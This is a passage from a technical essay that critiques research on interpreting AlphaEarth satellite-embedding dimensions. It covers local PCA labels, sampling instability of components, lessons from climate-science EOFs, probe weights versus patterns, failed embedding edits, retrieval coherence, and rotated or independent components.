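Changing the temperatures in the table to 5, 25, 10 and 30 would not change the name, because the procedure never uses them. But if the dictionary listed X as vegetation, the same four fields would give a vegetation label.

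A dictionary from another country could also produce different names. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* reports that, in Moroccan farmland, A30 is the dimension most strongly correlated with shortwave-infrared reflectance (ρ between 0.58 and 0.67). No dimension can be named after this reflectance using the American dictionary, because its 26 variables don't include it.

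The obvious remedy is to correlate the top dimensions with the environmental variables inside each neighbourhood. Rahman's dataset has all the variables needed, but some are too coarse. Air temperature has a resolution of 4 km, so a circle 27 km wide contains fewer than 40 distinct cells. Evapotranspiration has a resolution of 11 km, which gives about five. A local test could therefore work for greenness, which is measured at 1 km, but hardly for evapotranspiration.

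### The regional profiles

Temperature dimensions dominate 36% of the 10,000 locations, vegetation dimensions 23%, hydrology 12% and soil 10%. Of the 64 dimensions, 26 (41%) have a temperature variable as their strongest rank correlation, so picking a dimension at random at each location would give a temperature label more often than the local PCA did. Temperature's lead therefore doesn't show that it is the most important source of local variation.

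If Rahman and colleagues instead added up the loadings within each theme, a theme with 26 dimensions would have the largest total in most locations because of its size alone. The 36% figure would then suggest that temperature dimensions vary less than others locally. Shuffling the dictionary labels would show how often each theme should have the largest total by chance.

The map of themes also depends on which of the dictionary's three sets of labels is used. The random forest labels assign 38 dimensions to urban, hydrology and terrain variables and only 26 to temperature, vegetation and all other variables, so they would produce a very different map from the same local components.

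Besides those for the Great Plains and the Pacific Northwest, Rahman and colleagues name the leading dimensions for the Mountain West.

| Region | Leading dimensions | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Great Plains | A59, A15, A27 | Temperature |
| Pacific Northwest | A48, A18, A11 | Vegetation |
| Mountain West | A33, A18, A14 | Soil, hydrology and terrain |

A18 is among the leading dimensions in five of the six regions. Its dictionary variable is evapotranspiration, the water that evaporates from soil and passes out of plants. Rahman and colleagues label it a vegetation dimension in the Pacific Northwest and a soil, hydrology or terrain dimension in the Mountain West. Both labels are reasonable because evapotranspiration depends on both plants and water, but the change of theme comes from the researchers' naming, not from the local data.

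A14 is harder to explain because the Mountain West theme leaves out temperature, although rank correlation and the random forests both link A14 to night-time surface temperature. The theme may come from the transformer's label, which must differ from the other two because no dimension has the same label from all three methods.

The temperature label for the Great Plains also looks doubtful because average air temperature there changes by only roughly 1°C per 100 km from north to south. A flat neighbourhood 27 km wide therefore covers about a quarter of a degree, while crops, soils and irrigation can change from one field to the next. A59 might still follow surface temperature locally, which varies more than air temperature because irrigated fields are cooler than dry ones on a summer day. But it could just as well follow the crops themselves, and the regional profile doesn't distinguish between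 these explanations.

The themes also change with the size of the neighbourhood. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 20 to 2,000 neighbours, terrain and soil were more often dominant in small neighbourhoods, and temperature and climate in large ones. This makes sense because terrain can change within a few kilometres, while climate usually changes over longer distances. The figure of 36% therefore describes neighbourhoods of 100 points, and no single size is correct.

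### How different are local and national directions?

To compare the local and national results, Rahman and colleagues measured the angle θ between the first component at each location and the first component for the whole country. They averaged |cos θ|, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The absolute value is necessary because a component still describes the same line when the signs of all its loadings are reversed.

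The average alignment was 0.169, or an angle of about 80 degrees. Rahman and colleagues call this barely above a random baseline of 0.125, which is 1/√64, the root mean square of cos θ for random directions in 64 dimensions. But the mean of |cos θ| is smaller, approximately √(2/(64π)) = 0.10, and they use 0.10 when they compare temperature probes.

A second problem is that the embeddings don't vary equally in all 64 dimensions. Their participation ratio is 13.3, so one could instead compare the result with random directions in about 13 dimensions, where the mean is √(2/(13.3π)) = 0.22. Another possible baseline is how well the difference between two randomly chosen places in the country would align with the first national component. This is roughly 0.3, since that component holds 17.6% of the variance.

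| Baseline | Expected alignment | How 0.169 compares |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions in 64 dimensions, mean | 0.10 | Clearly higher |
| Random directions in 64 dimensions, root mean square | 0.125 | Slightly higher, but a different kind of average |
| Random directions in 13 effective dimensions, mean | 0.22 | Lower |
| Differences between random places, mean | About 0.3 | Much lower |

If the chance baseline is 0.10, the national component still has some local relevance. The gap of 0.07 is too large to be a sampling accident, because even 300 independent locations would give a standard error of only about 0.004. If the chance baseline is 0.22 or 0.3, the local components align with the national one less than chance would predict.

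The last baseline is the most informative because it accounts for how much the data vary in each direction. Comparison with it suggests that nearby places tend to differ in other ways than distant places do. The first national component follows moisture and vegetation, which separate Louisiana from Nevada but may vary little within one county. Local directions would then differ from the national one systematically, rather than being aligned with it almost at random.

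With 2,000 neighbours, the alignment rises to 0.210. This is still low, but 2,000 grid points cover a circle only about 120 km wide, or 0.15% of the country. The alignment must reach 1 when the neighbourhood includes every point, because the local components are then the same as those of the whole dataset.

The first local and national components can have low alignment even when the directions are the same and only their order differs. Suppose the country varies most in moisture and second most in temperature, while one valley varies most in temperature and second most in moisture. Both could have the same two components in opposite order, and the alignment of their first components would be zero. Measuring how much local variance the leading national components explain together would avoid this problem.

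### Why components with similar variance are unstable

Principal component analysis is unstable when two directions have nearly the same variance. If two dimensions each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.01, the first component has loadings of 0.71 and 0.71. If the correlation is −0.01, the loadings are 0.71 and −0.71, so the component has turned by 90 degrees. In a sample of 100 independent points, two unrelated dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, by chance, so the direction of the first component depends on which points were sampled rather than on the land.

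Climate scientists use a rule that North and others published in 1982 to recognise such cases. Under this rule, the sampling error of an eigenvalue λ is about λ√(2/N), where N is the number of independent samples. If the error ranges of two eigenvalues overlap, their components may be arbitrary mixtures of the true ones.

For N = 100, the error is 14%. An eigenvalue of 10 then has a range of 8.6 to 11.4, which overlaps with the range of 6.9 to 9.1 for an eigenvalue of 8. To avoid overlap, the second eigenvalue must be less than about 75% of the first.

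The rule gives the error in the variance but not in the direction. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, derived a formula for the direction. If γ is the ratio of the smaller eigenvalue to the larger, the typical angle by which sampling mixes the two components, in radians, is

√(γ/N) / (1 − γ).

As γ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the error grows rapidly. The formula holds only while the angle is well below 1 radian, or 57 degrees.

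N counts independent samples, and neighbouring places are not independent. Monthly air-pressure data have the same problem because one month resembles the next, so Quadrelli and colleagues replaced N with N(1 − r²)/(1 + r²), where r is the correlation between successive months. This reduced N from 168 winter months to about 150 for the lower atmosphere and 110 for the stratosphere.

On a map, each point resembles its neighbours in two directions, so the reduction applies roughly twice. If adjacent grid points have a correlation of 0.5 after subtracting the local average, 100 points are equivalent to about 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 independent ones. The true correlation for AlphaEarth could be higher or lower, and probably varies between dimensions.

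| Second eigenvalue divided by first | Typical error with 100 independent points | Typical error with 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8° | 14° |
| 0.65 | 13° | 22° |
| 0.80 | 26° | About 43° |
| 0.90 | Too large for the formula | Too large for the formula |

Including the same places in several years would further reduce the number of independent points. Rahman's full dataset pools seven years, and Google describes the embedding space as consistent across years, so an unchanged field should have almost the same embedding each year. If a neighbourhood included every year, its 100 points would represent only about 14 places and cover a circle about 10 km wide. The reported span is 25 to 50 km, which suggests that Rahman and colleagues used one year per place.

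### How much of the reported rotation could be noise?

The local participation ratio roughly indicates how close the local eigenvalues are to each other. If each eigenvalue is a fixed fraction q of the one before, the participation ratio is (1 + q)/(1 − q). A ratio of 10.0 then gives q = 0.82, which is above the limit of about 0.75. Real eigenvalues may not fall this regularly, but many neighbourhoods probably have first and second components that 100 points can't separate reliably.

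Quadrelli and colleagues calculated that when the second eigenvalue is more than 80% of the first, the first component needs over 500 independent samples for an expected correlation of 0.975 with its true direction. Rahman and colleagues had 100 points per location, not all of them independent.

This matters most for Rahman and colleagues' result on tangent spaces. A tangent space is the flat space that best fits the data near a point, and the leading local components define it. They compared the tangent spaces of adjacent probe locations, found an angle of more than 60 degrees in 84% of cases, and concluded that the tangent space turns substantially across the country.

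The 84% should also be compared with chance. Two random lines are more than 60 degrees apart over 99.9% of the time in 64 dimensions and about 93% of the time in 13 dimensions. By this standard, adjacent locations are more alike than chance, though the comparison is exact only for single directions. Tangent spaces with several dimensions have several angles between them, and the largest can be close to 90 degrees even if the spaces share all but one direction.

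Sampling noise also affects both spaces in each comparison. Suppose two adjacent locations have the same true components, and each eigenvalue is 0.82 times the one before it. With 100 independent points at each location, Quadrelli's approximation gives a correlation of about 0.8 between each estimated first component and its true direction. The correlation between the two estimates would then be about 0.8² = 0.64, which is an angle of 50 degrees with no real rotation. With 36 independent points, the errors are too large to give an exact angle, but 60 degrees would be unsurprising.

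A large part of the tangent-angle result could therefore be noise. Tangent spaces that include several components may be more stable than single components, because mixing components within the space does not rotate it. However, the space still rotates when one of its components mixes with the first component left out, and such mixing is more likely among the smaller components because their eigenvalues are usually even more similar.

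Noise is a much weaker explanation for the low alignment between local and national components. If every neighbourhood had the national covariance matrix, a first component estimated from 100 independent points would have an alignment of about 0.9 with the national one, or about 0.8 if estimated from 36. The observed alignment was 0.169. Using 2,000 points instead of 100 would reduce the eigenvalue error from 14% to 3% if the points were independent, but the alignment rose only to 0.210. Most of the difference between local and national directions must therefore be real.

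Small samples also affect the claim that neighbourhoods are simpler than the country as a whole, which is based on a local participation ratio of 10.0, compared with 13.3 nationally. The correction from Chun and colleagues raises the local value to about 11.1 if the 100 points are independent. If they are equivalent to only 40 independent points, the corrected value is 13.3, the same as the national one.

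Rahman and colleagues also found that the first component explains a smaller share of the variance in larger neighbourhoods, which they attribute to the greater variety of land. Some of the decline is probably a sampling effect. Quadrelli and colleagues explain that small samples tend to overestimate the largest eigenvalues and underestimate the smallest, and that this bias shrinks as more points are added.

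The names may be less sensitive to noise than the components. If two components mix, their loadings change, but the variance of each dimension stays the same, and a dimension's importance depends largely on its variance. Estimating that variance from 100 independent points gives an error of about 14%, enough to reorder dimensions that are nearly tied for third place, but averaging over the many locations in a region removes most of this error. A59's place in the Great Plains profile is therefore probably reproducible, though its label may be wrong.

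Splitting each neighbourhood in half would show how much of the apparent rotation between neighbourhoods is noise. One could divide each neighbourhood into compact blocks, assign half the blocks to each of two groups, and compute the components of each group separately. If the components of the two halves typically differ by 60 degrees, a 60-degree difference between adjacent neighbourhoods is no evidence of rotation. The comparison between neighbourhoods should also use halves, because components computed from fewer points are noisier.

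A simulation could address the same question by giving every location the same covariance matrix, reproducing the similarity between neighbouring points and running the whole procedure on the artificial data. Any rotation in the output would then come from sampling. The simulation would also show how often the top dimension and its theme change by chance.

More data would help. A circle 27 km wide contains over five million AlphaEarth embeddings, but Rahman and colleagues used about 100. Adding points between the existing ones would give diminishing returns because close neighbours are so similar. They would also bring in finer detail, unless the embeddings were first averaged to the 1 km scale Rahman used.

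### What climate scientists learned about naming components

Climate scientists have analysed their data with principal components since Edward Lorenz introduced the method to meteorology in 1956. They call the components empirical orthogonal functions, or EOFs. Each is a pattern on a map, such as high pressure over the Arctic with low pressure farther south. Researchers have often named these patterns and treated them as physical processes.

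Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009) review this practice in *Empirical Orthogonal Functions* and conclude that one can't generally expect a single component to have its own physical meaning. They assume unlimited data throughout, so the problems they describe would remain even without sampling noise.

One of their examples, from Ambaum and others, uses constructed data in which the true causes are known. Let x and z be independent variables with a variance of 1, and let y = −x − z. The first principal component has loadings on (x, y, z) proportional to (1, −2, 1) and explains 75% of the variance. It combines x and z, although they are unrelated, because both are related to y. The second component, with loadings proportional to (1, 0, −1), explains the remaining 25% and also combines x and z.

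The example comes from a dispute over air pressure in the Northern Hemisphere, with x for the North Atlantic, y for the Arctic and z for the North Pacific. An analysis of the whole hemisphere gives a ring-shaped pattern, the Northern Annular Mode. An analysis of the Atlantic sector alone gives the North Atlantic Oscillation. The monthly values of the two patterns have a correlation of 0.95, so they describe nearly the same variation. But the hemispheric name suggests that the Atlantic and Pacific vary together, and Clara Deser found in 2000 that they are only weakly correlated.

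A label for A59 based on local loadings could mislead in the same way. If A59 varies with both crops and soil, a component can combine the two even where they are unrelated, and a single name would hide this.

Principal components are also hard to interpret because they must be at right angles, while real causes may not be. Climate Data Guide's *Empirical Orthogonal Function (EOF) Analysis and Rotated EOF Analysis* lists this constraint as one of two factors that hinder physical interpretation. Suppose two independent processes of equal strength act along directions 45 degrees apart. The first component lies halfway between them and holds 85% of the variance. The second is at right angles to the first, so neither component matches either process. Dommenget and Latif examined this kind of problem in 2002, using constructed data with known modes.

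A component can also combine two properties of a single phenomenon. Monahan and colleagues describe a model of the jet stream, a band of strong wind that varies in strength and in latitude. When changes in latitude are large enough, the first component is a pair of opposite wind changes on either side of the jet. Its value at any time is proportional to the jet's displacement multiplied by its strength. The label "jet position" would be only partly right, because we can't tell from a change in the component alone how far the jet has moved.

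Uncorrelated components are also not necessarily independent. In the tropical Pacific, the first component of sea surface temperature is strongly positive during El Niño and strongly negative during La Niña. The second component tends to be positive during both, so its correlation with the first is zero even though the two are clearly related. Naming the second component as if it were a separate phenomenon would miss this connection.

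### Patterns from the shape of the area

The size and shape of the study area alone can produce patterns. Monahan and colleagues give the example of points along a line, where each value depends partly on the next and the statistics are the same everywhere. The principal components are then smooth waves, and the length of the line sets the longest wavelength. Someone could easily mistake the first wave for a real contrast between the two ends.

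In local PCA of embeddings, each component is a pattern across the 64 dimensions. Each location has a score on every component, and the scores for each component form a map. In a small circle of land, the first component will often capture whatever changes steadily from one side to the other. Its loadings will be high on dimensions that vary over about the width of the circle.

This could explain why the dominant theme changes from terrain and soil to temperature and climate as neighbourhoods grow. Variables that change over short distances already have most of their variation within a small neighbourhood, while climate variables gain variance as the neighbourhood widens. A temperature label may therefore depend as much on the width of the neighbourhood as on the region.

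Monahan and colleagues mention a test that Dommenget proposed in 2007, the stochastic null hypothesis, which compares the observed components with those of random data whose statistics are uniform over the same area. For AlphaEarth, one could simulate 64 dimensions with realistic variances and spatial scales that are the same in every region. If the simulated neighbourhoods had the same leading dimensions as the Great Plains, one would not need the Great Plains' climate to explain the regional profile.

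### The case for and against rotating components

Many climate scientists rotate their leading components before naming them. They replace these components with weighted combinations of them that are easier to describe, usually ones with a few large loadings and most others close to zero. In the example of x, y and z, rotation might recover one pattern that involves only x and y and another that involves only y and z.

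The argument for rotation is strongest when several eigenvalues are close together. The data can't show which directions within such a group are the true components, so choosing simpler ones loses little. Quadrelli and colleagues warn against keeping only part of such a group.

Rotation also requires choosing how many components to keep and how to scale them, and both choices can change the result. If the components have length 1, rotating them keeps them at right angles but generally makes their scores correlated. This rotation could not recover both of the processes that lie 45 degrees apart. Methods that allow other angles could, but they need a different rule for choosing directions.

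Monahan and colleagues accept that rotated components can be useful, but point out that rotation uses no physical knowledge of the system. They say the same of independent component analysis, which looks for patterns whose scores are statistically independent. A component with simple loadings is easier to name, but the name may be wrong, so a physical interpretation needs separate evidence, such as measurements or a model of the process.

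## Does a concept keep the same direction from place to place?

The rotation of local principal components is only indirect evidence of how AlphaEarth encodes temperature or rain, because the components were computed from the embeddings alone. Rahman and colleagues tested the variables directly by training probes for them at different scales and comparing the probes' directions. They also moved embeddings along these directions to see whether they could change one variable without changing the others.

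### How a probe gives one direction

A linear probe predicts a variable y from an embedding u as b + w·u, where w is a list of 64 weights, one for each dimension. Rahman and colleagues used ridge regression, which chooses b and w to minimise

Σ(y − b − w·u)² + α|w|².

The sum is the squared error over all the places. The other term penalises large weights, which would otherwise grow out of control when dimensions overlap. The solution is

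w = (C + (α/N)I)⁻¹ c,

where N is the number of places, I is the identity matrix, C is the covariance matrix of the dimensions, and c lists each dimension's covariance with y. The weights therefore depend on how the dimensions vary with one another as well as on how they vary with y. Dividing w by its length gives the probe's direction, along which the prediction rises fastest.

Rahman and colleagues trained these probes on the whole country, on each of five regions, and on the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 locations. The national probes' R² ranged from 0.84 for precipitation to 0.98 for elevation. The local precipitation probes fitted better than the national precipitation probe, with a median R² of 0.93, but their directions had little in common with its direction.

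| Variable | Similarity of local and national directions | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | 0.14 | 82° |
| Temperature | 0.21 | 78° |
| EVI (greenness) | 0.28 | 74° |
| Elevation | 0.36 | 69° |
| Random directions | 0.10 | 84° |

The random value of 0.10 is again an average of |cos θ|. Ignoring the sign makes sense for principal components, whose signs are arbitrary, but a probe's direction points towards higher values of its variable. The absolute value therefore counts a local temperature direction exactly opposite to the national one as perfect agreement. If the signs were kept, random directions would average zero, so even a small positive average over 500 locations would be evidence of a shared direction.

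One direction can predict elevation across the country with an R² of 0.98 and still differ greatly from the local directions, because 2% of the variance remains unexplained. If elevations have a standard deviation of 700 metres, the typical error is about 100 metres. Many neighbourhoods on the plains have a smaller difference than that between their highest and lowest points, so the national direction could be useless there.

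### Shifts, transfers and analogies

In the targeted shift experiment, Rahman and colleagues added a multiple of a direction to a place's embedding and looked up the closest real embeddings. They then checked how much the target variable and the other variables had changed. A perfect edit would change the target by the intended amount and leave the other variables the same.

The directions first came from principal components. National components did barely better than random directions. Local components changed the target variable somewhat more precisely, but also changed other variables substantially.

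Probe directions did worse than local components, even though the probes predicted their variables well. A shift of one standard deviation (1σ) changed the target by an average of 0.073σ with local components and only 0.007σ with probe directions. For a temperature with a standard deviation of 5°C, those changes would be about 0.4°C and 0.04°C. Larger shifts did not give high precision either.

The other two experiments, property transfer and analogy, used directions from principal components. Property transfer is meant to give one place a property of another, such as its rainfall, while keeping everything else the same. An analogy adds the difference between two places to a third, much as "king − man + woman" lands near "queen" in some word embeddings. If B is a wetter version of A, then C + B − A should be a wetter version of C. Neither experiment produced embeddings with the expected environmental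 properties.

The gap between 0.073σ and 0.007σ may partly reflect step length. If 1σ means one standard deviation of the embeddings along the chosen direction, a step along a leading principal component is long because the embeddings vary most in that direction. They can vary very little along a probe's direction, so a step there may be too short to reach a different real embedding. Using steps of equal length would make the comparison fairer.

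Looking up real places also limits how well any edit can score. Suppose we want a Colorado valley to be 5°C warmer at the same elevation, with the same soil and plants. There may be no such place in the United States, in which case the closest real embedding must differ in other ways, even if the edit was perfect.

### Averaging is easier than editing

Google describes the embeddings as "designed to be linearly composable". According to its catalogue entry, the embeddings keep their meaning and distance relationships when users average them to a coarser resolution or transform them with vector arithmetic. Rahman and colleagues tested the claim about arithmetic but not the one about averaging.

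Averaging works with any linear probe, because the average prediction for several squares equals the prediction for their average embedding:

mean(b + w·u) = b + w·mean(u).

This holds for any weights and however the embeddings curve, so it doesn't require a concept to have the same direction everywhere. Rescaling the average to length 1 breaks the equation. It also discards useful information, because the average's length reflects how mixed the area is. For example, two embeddings of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart have an average of length 0.87.

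Corley, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Patches*, averaged AlphaEarth embeddings over satellite image patches 640 metres wide, each with one of ten land-cover labels. A linear classifier using these averages reached an accuracy of 95.5% when training and test patches were mixed geographically, and 84.0% when they came from separate ranges of longitude. Adding each dimension's minimum, maximum and standard deviation raised the accuracy across longitudes to 90.6%. The average therefore keeps most of the information about land cover, but loses some that helps in new areas.

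Editing is much more demanding because it needs a direction that changes one variable, leaves the others unchanged and produces an embedding that a real place could have. The failed shifts are evidence against Google's claim about vector arithmetic, at least for the directions Rahman and colleagues tried. But probe weights may be the wrong directions even in an embedding where editing would work.

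### A probe's weights and a variable's pattern

A probe predicts a variable from a weighted combination of the dimensions. Its weights can point in a very different direction from the variable's pattern, which describes how the dimensions change when the variable changes.

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, X and Y. One unit of temperature T always adds (1, 0) to the embedding, one unit of irrigation I adds (1, 1), and one unit of tree cover F adds (1, −1). On the plains only temperature and irrigation vary, and in the mountains only temperature and tree cover do. Where they vary, the variables are independent and each has a variance of 1.

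| Region | X | Y | How to recover temperature | Probe weights | Temperature's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plains | T + I | I | X − Y | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Mountains | T + F | −F | X + Y | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both probes are exact, yet their weights are at right angles because each probe has to cancel a different unwanted influence. Temperature has the same effect on the embedding in both regions, and the space is not curved.

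Now suppose temperature varies much more across the country than within a region, with a national variance of 100. A probe trained on equal numbers of places from both regions would use almost only X, and its national R² would be 0.99. Within either region its R² would be close to zero, because X mixes temperature equally with irrigation or tree cover there. This simple embedding thus reproduces the main finding of Rahman and colleagues, that good probes exist at both scales but have different directions.

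The example also shows that shifting an embedding along the weights for one variable can change another. On the plains, adding the weights (1, −1) to an embedding raises temperature by two units but also lowers irrigation by one. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises temperature by one unit and leaves irrigation unchanged.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about the same problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In one of their two-dimensional examples, the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, although the second contains no information about the classes and is useful only for cancelling noise in the first. A surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

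Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for converting weights into a pattern. For a single variable, the pattern is proportional to Cw, the covariance matrix times the weights. On the plains, X has a variance of 2, Y has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 1, so the weights (1, −1) become (1, 0), which is the correct pattern. For ordinary regression without a penalty, the pattern is proportional to c, the covariances between the dimensions and the variable.

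The dimension dictionary's rank correlations are therefore closer to patterns, while permutation importance in a linear model depends directly on the weights. This is another reason the two methods can give different results.

Haufe and colleagues measured how much the difference between weights and patterns matters by simulating 100 datasets, each with 64 channels and 1,000 samples. The signal had the same pattern in every dataset, but the noise varied. Weights fitted without a penalty had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. A ridge-like penalty raised this to 0.76, while patterns calculated from the weights reached 0.96 or more. The weights also varied much more between datasets than the patterns did.

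In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found the same in image models. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions to compare a model's internal values for the same image with and without one. They also tested changes in brightness and in the body parts of artificial birds. In every layer of the model they examined in detail, patterns matched the true direction better than weights did, but weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Weights are therefore better for predicting a variable, and patterns are better for changing it.

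Repeating the targeted shift with patterns would be a fairer test of AlphaEarth, but Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion to patterns can't separate variables that are correlated in the data. If warm places in a region are also low-lying, for example, the pattern for temperature includes the effect of elevation.

### Does curvature explain the different directions?

Rahman and colleagues attribute the changing directions mainly to curvature. In a curved space, a straight step soon leaves the region that contains real embeddings. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* gives an example from a model of a car on a mountain. The car's position is a single number, but the model represents it along a curve. Along a straight line between two points on that curve, the model's output becomes garbled, and the car sometimes jumps to an unrelated position. Something similar could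 happen in AlphaEarth, but this example is not evidence that it does.

Curvature can also change the direction of local probes even when the same weights predict the variable everywhere. Suppose the embeddings lie on a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and temperature equals the first coordinate. The weights (1, 0) are then exact everywhere. But halfway along the arc, neighbouring points differ only along the diagonal (0.71, −0.71), so a local ridge probe points along that diagonal, 45 degrees from the national probe.

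This happens because a local probe can learn only about the directions in which its neighbours differ, which may be few. Rahman and colleagues found an average local participation ratio of 10.0. *NeurEO* (2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 10 even for a diverse set of places across the United Kingdom.

If the neighbours varied equally in ten randomly oriented directions and not at all in the other 54, a local probe could recover only the part of the national direction that lies within those ten. Its similarity to the national probe would then be about √(10/64) = 0.40, even if the concept had the same direction everywhere and there was no noise. The real limit could be higher or lower, since a participation ratio is not a count of occupied directions, but 1 is clearly the wrong standard. Compared with 0.40, elevation's 0.36 looks like good agreement, and only precipitation is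 near the random value of 0.10.

### Do regions differ in what varies together?

The example of the plains and the mountains shows how regional differences alone could produce different probe directions. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, noting that local probes may capture relationships that need not hold elsewhere. In that case, such probes would be unsuitable for editing embeddings across the country.

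More seriously, the same embedding values could mean different things in different regions. Benson and colleagues give the example of a dimension that encodes deciduous forest where a model was trained but irrigated cropland elsewhere. The model would then map the cropland as forest. Checking whether the new embeddings resemble the training data might not catch the error, because the cropland's embeddings would look like those of the forest.

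Crop maps offer some evidence that, at least for four crops, the same few directions are useful from California to Mississippi. In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026) trained random forests on the embeddings to recognise these crops in four American counties and tested them in a fifth, repeating this with each of the five counties as the test. The average F1 score, which combines missed fields and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83. Three sets of hand-designed features scored at most 0.45. The first six principal components of the embedding, calculated without the test county, scored 0.85, while six random directions scored 0.59.

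Classifiers transferred much less well between the United States and India. For maize, rice and wheat, those using AlphaEarth kept 16–28% of the accuracy they had within one country, compared with 60–93% for those using features based on greenness and seasonal curves. Training on just 50 labelled fields per crop from the target country scored higher than training on those fields plus the other country's data (0.64 against 0.50 in one direction of transfer, and 0.97 against 0.92 in the other).

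This could mean that the direction representing a crop changes between continents, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. The Indian crops were sown in late 2020 and harvested by April 2021, so the embeddings for 2021 miss about half the season. Goyal and colleagues also averaged the embeddings over squares of 2.56 hectares, about 17 times the area of the median Indian field, so most of a typical square lay outside the field it was meant to describe. The result is a good reason not to reuse an American crop classifier in India, but it is weak evidence that the direction itself changes.

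### How stable are the local weights?

Each local probe fits 64 weights to 100 points. Even if the dimensions were unrelated, the other 63 would explain about 63/99 = 64% of any one dimension's variance by chance. Without a penalty, this overlap multiplies the sampling variance of each weight by about 2.8, as much as a correlation of 0.8 between two predictors would. *The GWmodel R package* (2013) treats correlations above 0.8 as a warning sign in local regressions.

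Geographers know this problem from geographically weighted regression, which fits a separate regression around each location. *GWmodel* (2013) cites simulations in which correlated predictors produced false spatial patterns in the weights. It recommends checking for such correlations at every location, because they can cause problems locally even when they cause none in the national regression. Ridge penalties reduce the instability, but they also pull the weights towards directions with high local variance, which differ between neighbourhoods.

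The good fit of the local precipitation probes doesn't rule out unstable weights. If Rahman and colleagues measured R² on the training points, fitting 64 weights without a penalty would give an R² of about 0.65 even if the precipitation values were replaced with random numbers. Testing on other points in the neighbourhood would be better, but precipitation changes so smoothly that any direction whose values change steadily from west to east might predict it. Replacing precipitation with an invented variable that rises evenly from west to east would test this. If the probes fit that variable equally well, the local "precipitation direction" would have little to do with precipitation.

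The differences between the four variables also suggest that instability explains some of the disagreement. Local directions agree best with the national ones for elevation and greenness, which can change considerably within a neighbourhood. They agree least for temperature and precipitation, which usually change little over 25 to 50 km and so give the probes less variation to fit. Curvature might produce the same pattern, but there is no obvious reason why it should.

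### An experiment to separate the explanations

Two measurements would distinguish the explanations. The first compares probes trained separately on two halves of each neighbourhood, with each half made up of compact blocks, as in the test suggested for local components. If the weights are unstable, the two probes will differ.

The other method is to compare matched pairs of places, much as Pahde and colleagues compared images with and without a timestamp. Within each region, the two places in a pair would differ in temperature but have nearly the same elevation, rainfall, soil and land cover. Subtracting the cooler place's embedding from the warmer one's and averaging over many pairs gives a direction for temperature in which the other variables largely cancel. One would then compare these directions between regions.

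| Explanation | Probes from two halves of a neighbourhood | Matched-pair directions in different regions |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable weights | Disagree | Agree |
| Different variables vary together in different regions | Agree | Agree |
| Curved encoding, or values whose meaning changes | Agree | Disagree |

Several explanations could be true at once, so the results would probably fall between these extremes. Matching also works only for variables researchers have measured. If warm places in Georgia are farmed differently from cool ones, and nobody recorded how, the effect of farming would remain in the average.

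Until someone runs this experiment, the low similarities are poor evidence that AlphaEarth encodes temperature differently from place to place. Regional differences, unstable weights and the small number of local directions could together explain most of the disagreement. Whatever their cause, the low similarities are still good evidence against using one local probe's weights elsewhere.

### Finding similar places still works

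Retrieval means searching a database for the embeddings closest to a given one. It avoids the main problems of editing because it doesn't need a direction for any concept and always returns real places. Distances don't depend on the choice of axes, so successful retrieval isn't evidence that single dimensions have meaningful labels.

Rahman and colleagues tested retrieval at 10,000 locations. For each location, they found the ten nearest embeddings and divided the standard deviation of each environmental variable among them by its mean. The average over all variables is the location's spread, and a low spread means that places with similar embeddings also have similar environments. They concluded that retrieval gives physically coherent results across most of the country, and their language-model agent relies on retrieval.

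Coherence varied by region, with the average spread lowest in the Great Plains (0.144) and highest in the Pacific Northwest (0.218). But the Great Plains are more uniform, so even ten randomly chosen places there would be fairly similar. To show that the embedding itself works better there, one would have to compare the spread with that of random places from the same region. It would also help to compare it with the spread of the ten nearest places on the map, since a search that did no better than those would add little.

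Dividing by the mean also distorts comparisons between regions. A standard deviation of 1°C counts as 10% where the mean temperature is 10°C, but as 50% where it is 2°C. Retrieval could also look better than it is because the database covers seven years. Unless the search excluded other years of the same place, up to six of the ten neighbours could be that place, with the same elevation and soil.

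The spread is partly predictable without environmental data. A linear model using five geometric measures, including intrinsic dimensionality and the angle between neighbouring tangent spaces, explained 32% of its variation. The best single predictor was the average distance to the ten neighbours (ρ = 0.48). A user can therefore treat a large distance as a warning that the places found may not be very similar, though the model leaves most of the variation in reliability unexplained.

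In *Earth Embeddings*, a survey of these products, Stewart, Fang and colleagues (2026) also consider retrieval more reliable than vector arithmetic, citing the results of Rahman and colleagues. They add that retrieval still lacks a common benchmark, and that the evidence for using embeddings in classification and regression is stronger.

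## Do rotated or sparse features earn clearer labels?

The dimensions A00 to A63 are one of many possible sets of axes for AlphaEarth's embeddings. If these dimensions mix concepts, researchers can compute new features from the 64 numbers and try to label those instead. Benson and colleagues compared several ways to compute such features for AlphaEarth and Tessera. Principal component analysis and two related methods replace the axes with the same number of new ones. Sparse autoencoders replace them with a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any one place.

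### Other sets of axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes towards the directions of greatest variance, so it can't distinguish between directions with equal variance. Independent component analysis (ICA) sometimes can. It finds directions along which the data look least like a bell curve, because a mixture of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves. Suppose two independent variables each equal −1 or 1 with equal probability. The variance is 1 in every direction, so PCA can't identify the original variables. The data take only two values along either variable's direction, but three along the diagonal (−1.41, 0 and 1.41), with zero twice as common as each of the others. The diagonal distribution is closer to a bell curve, so ICA recovers the two original variables.

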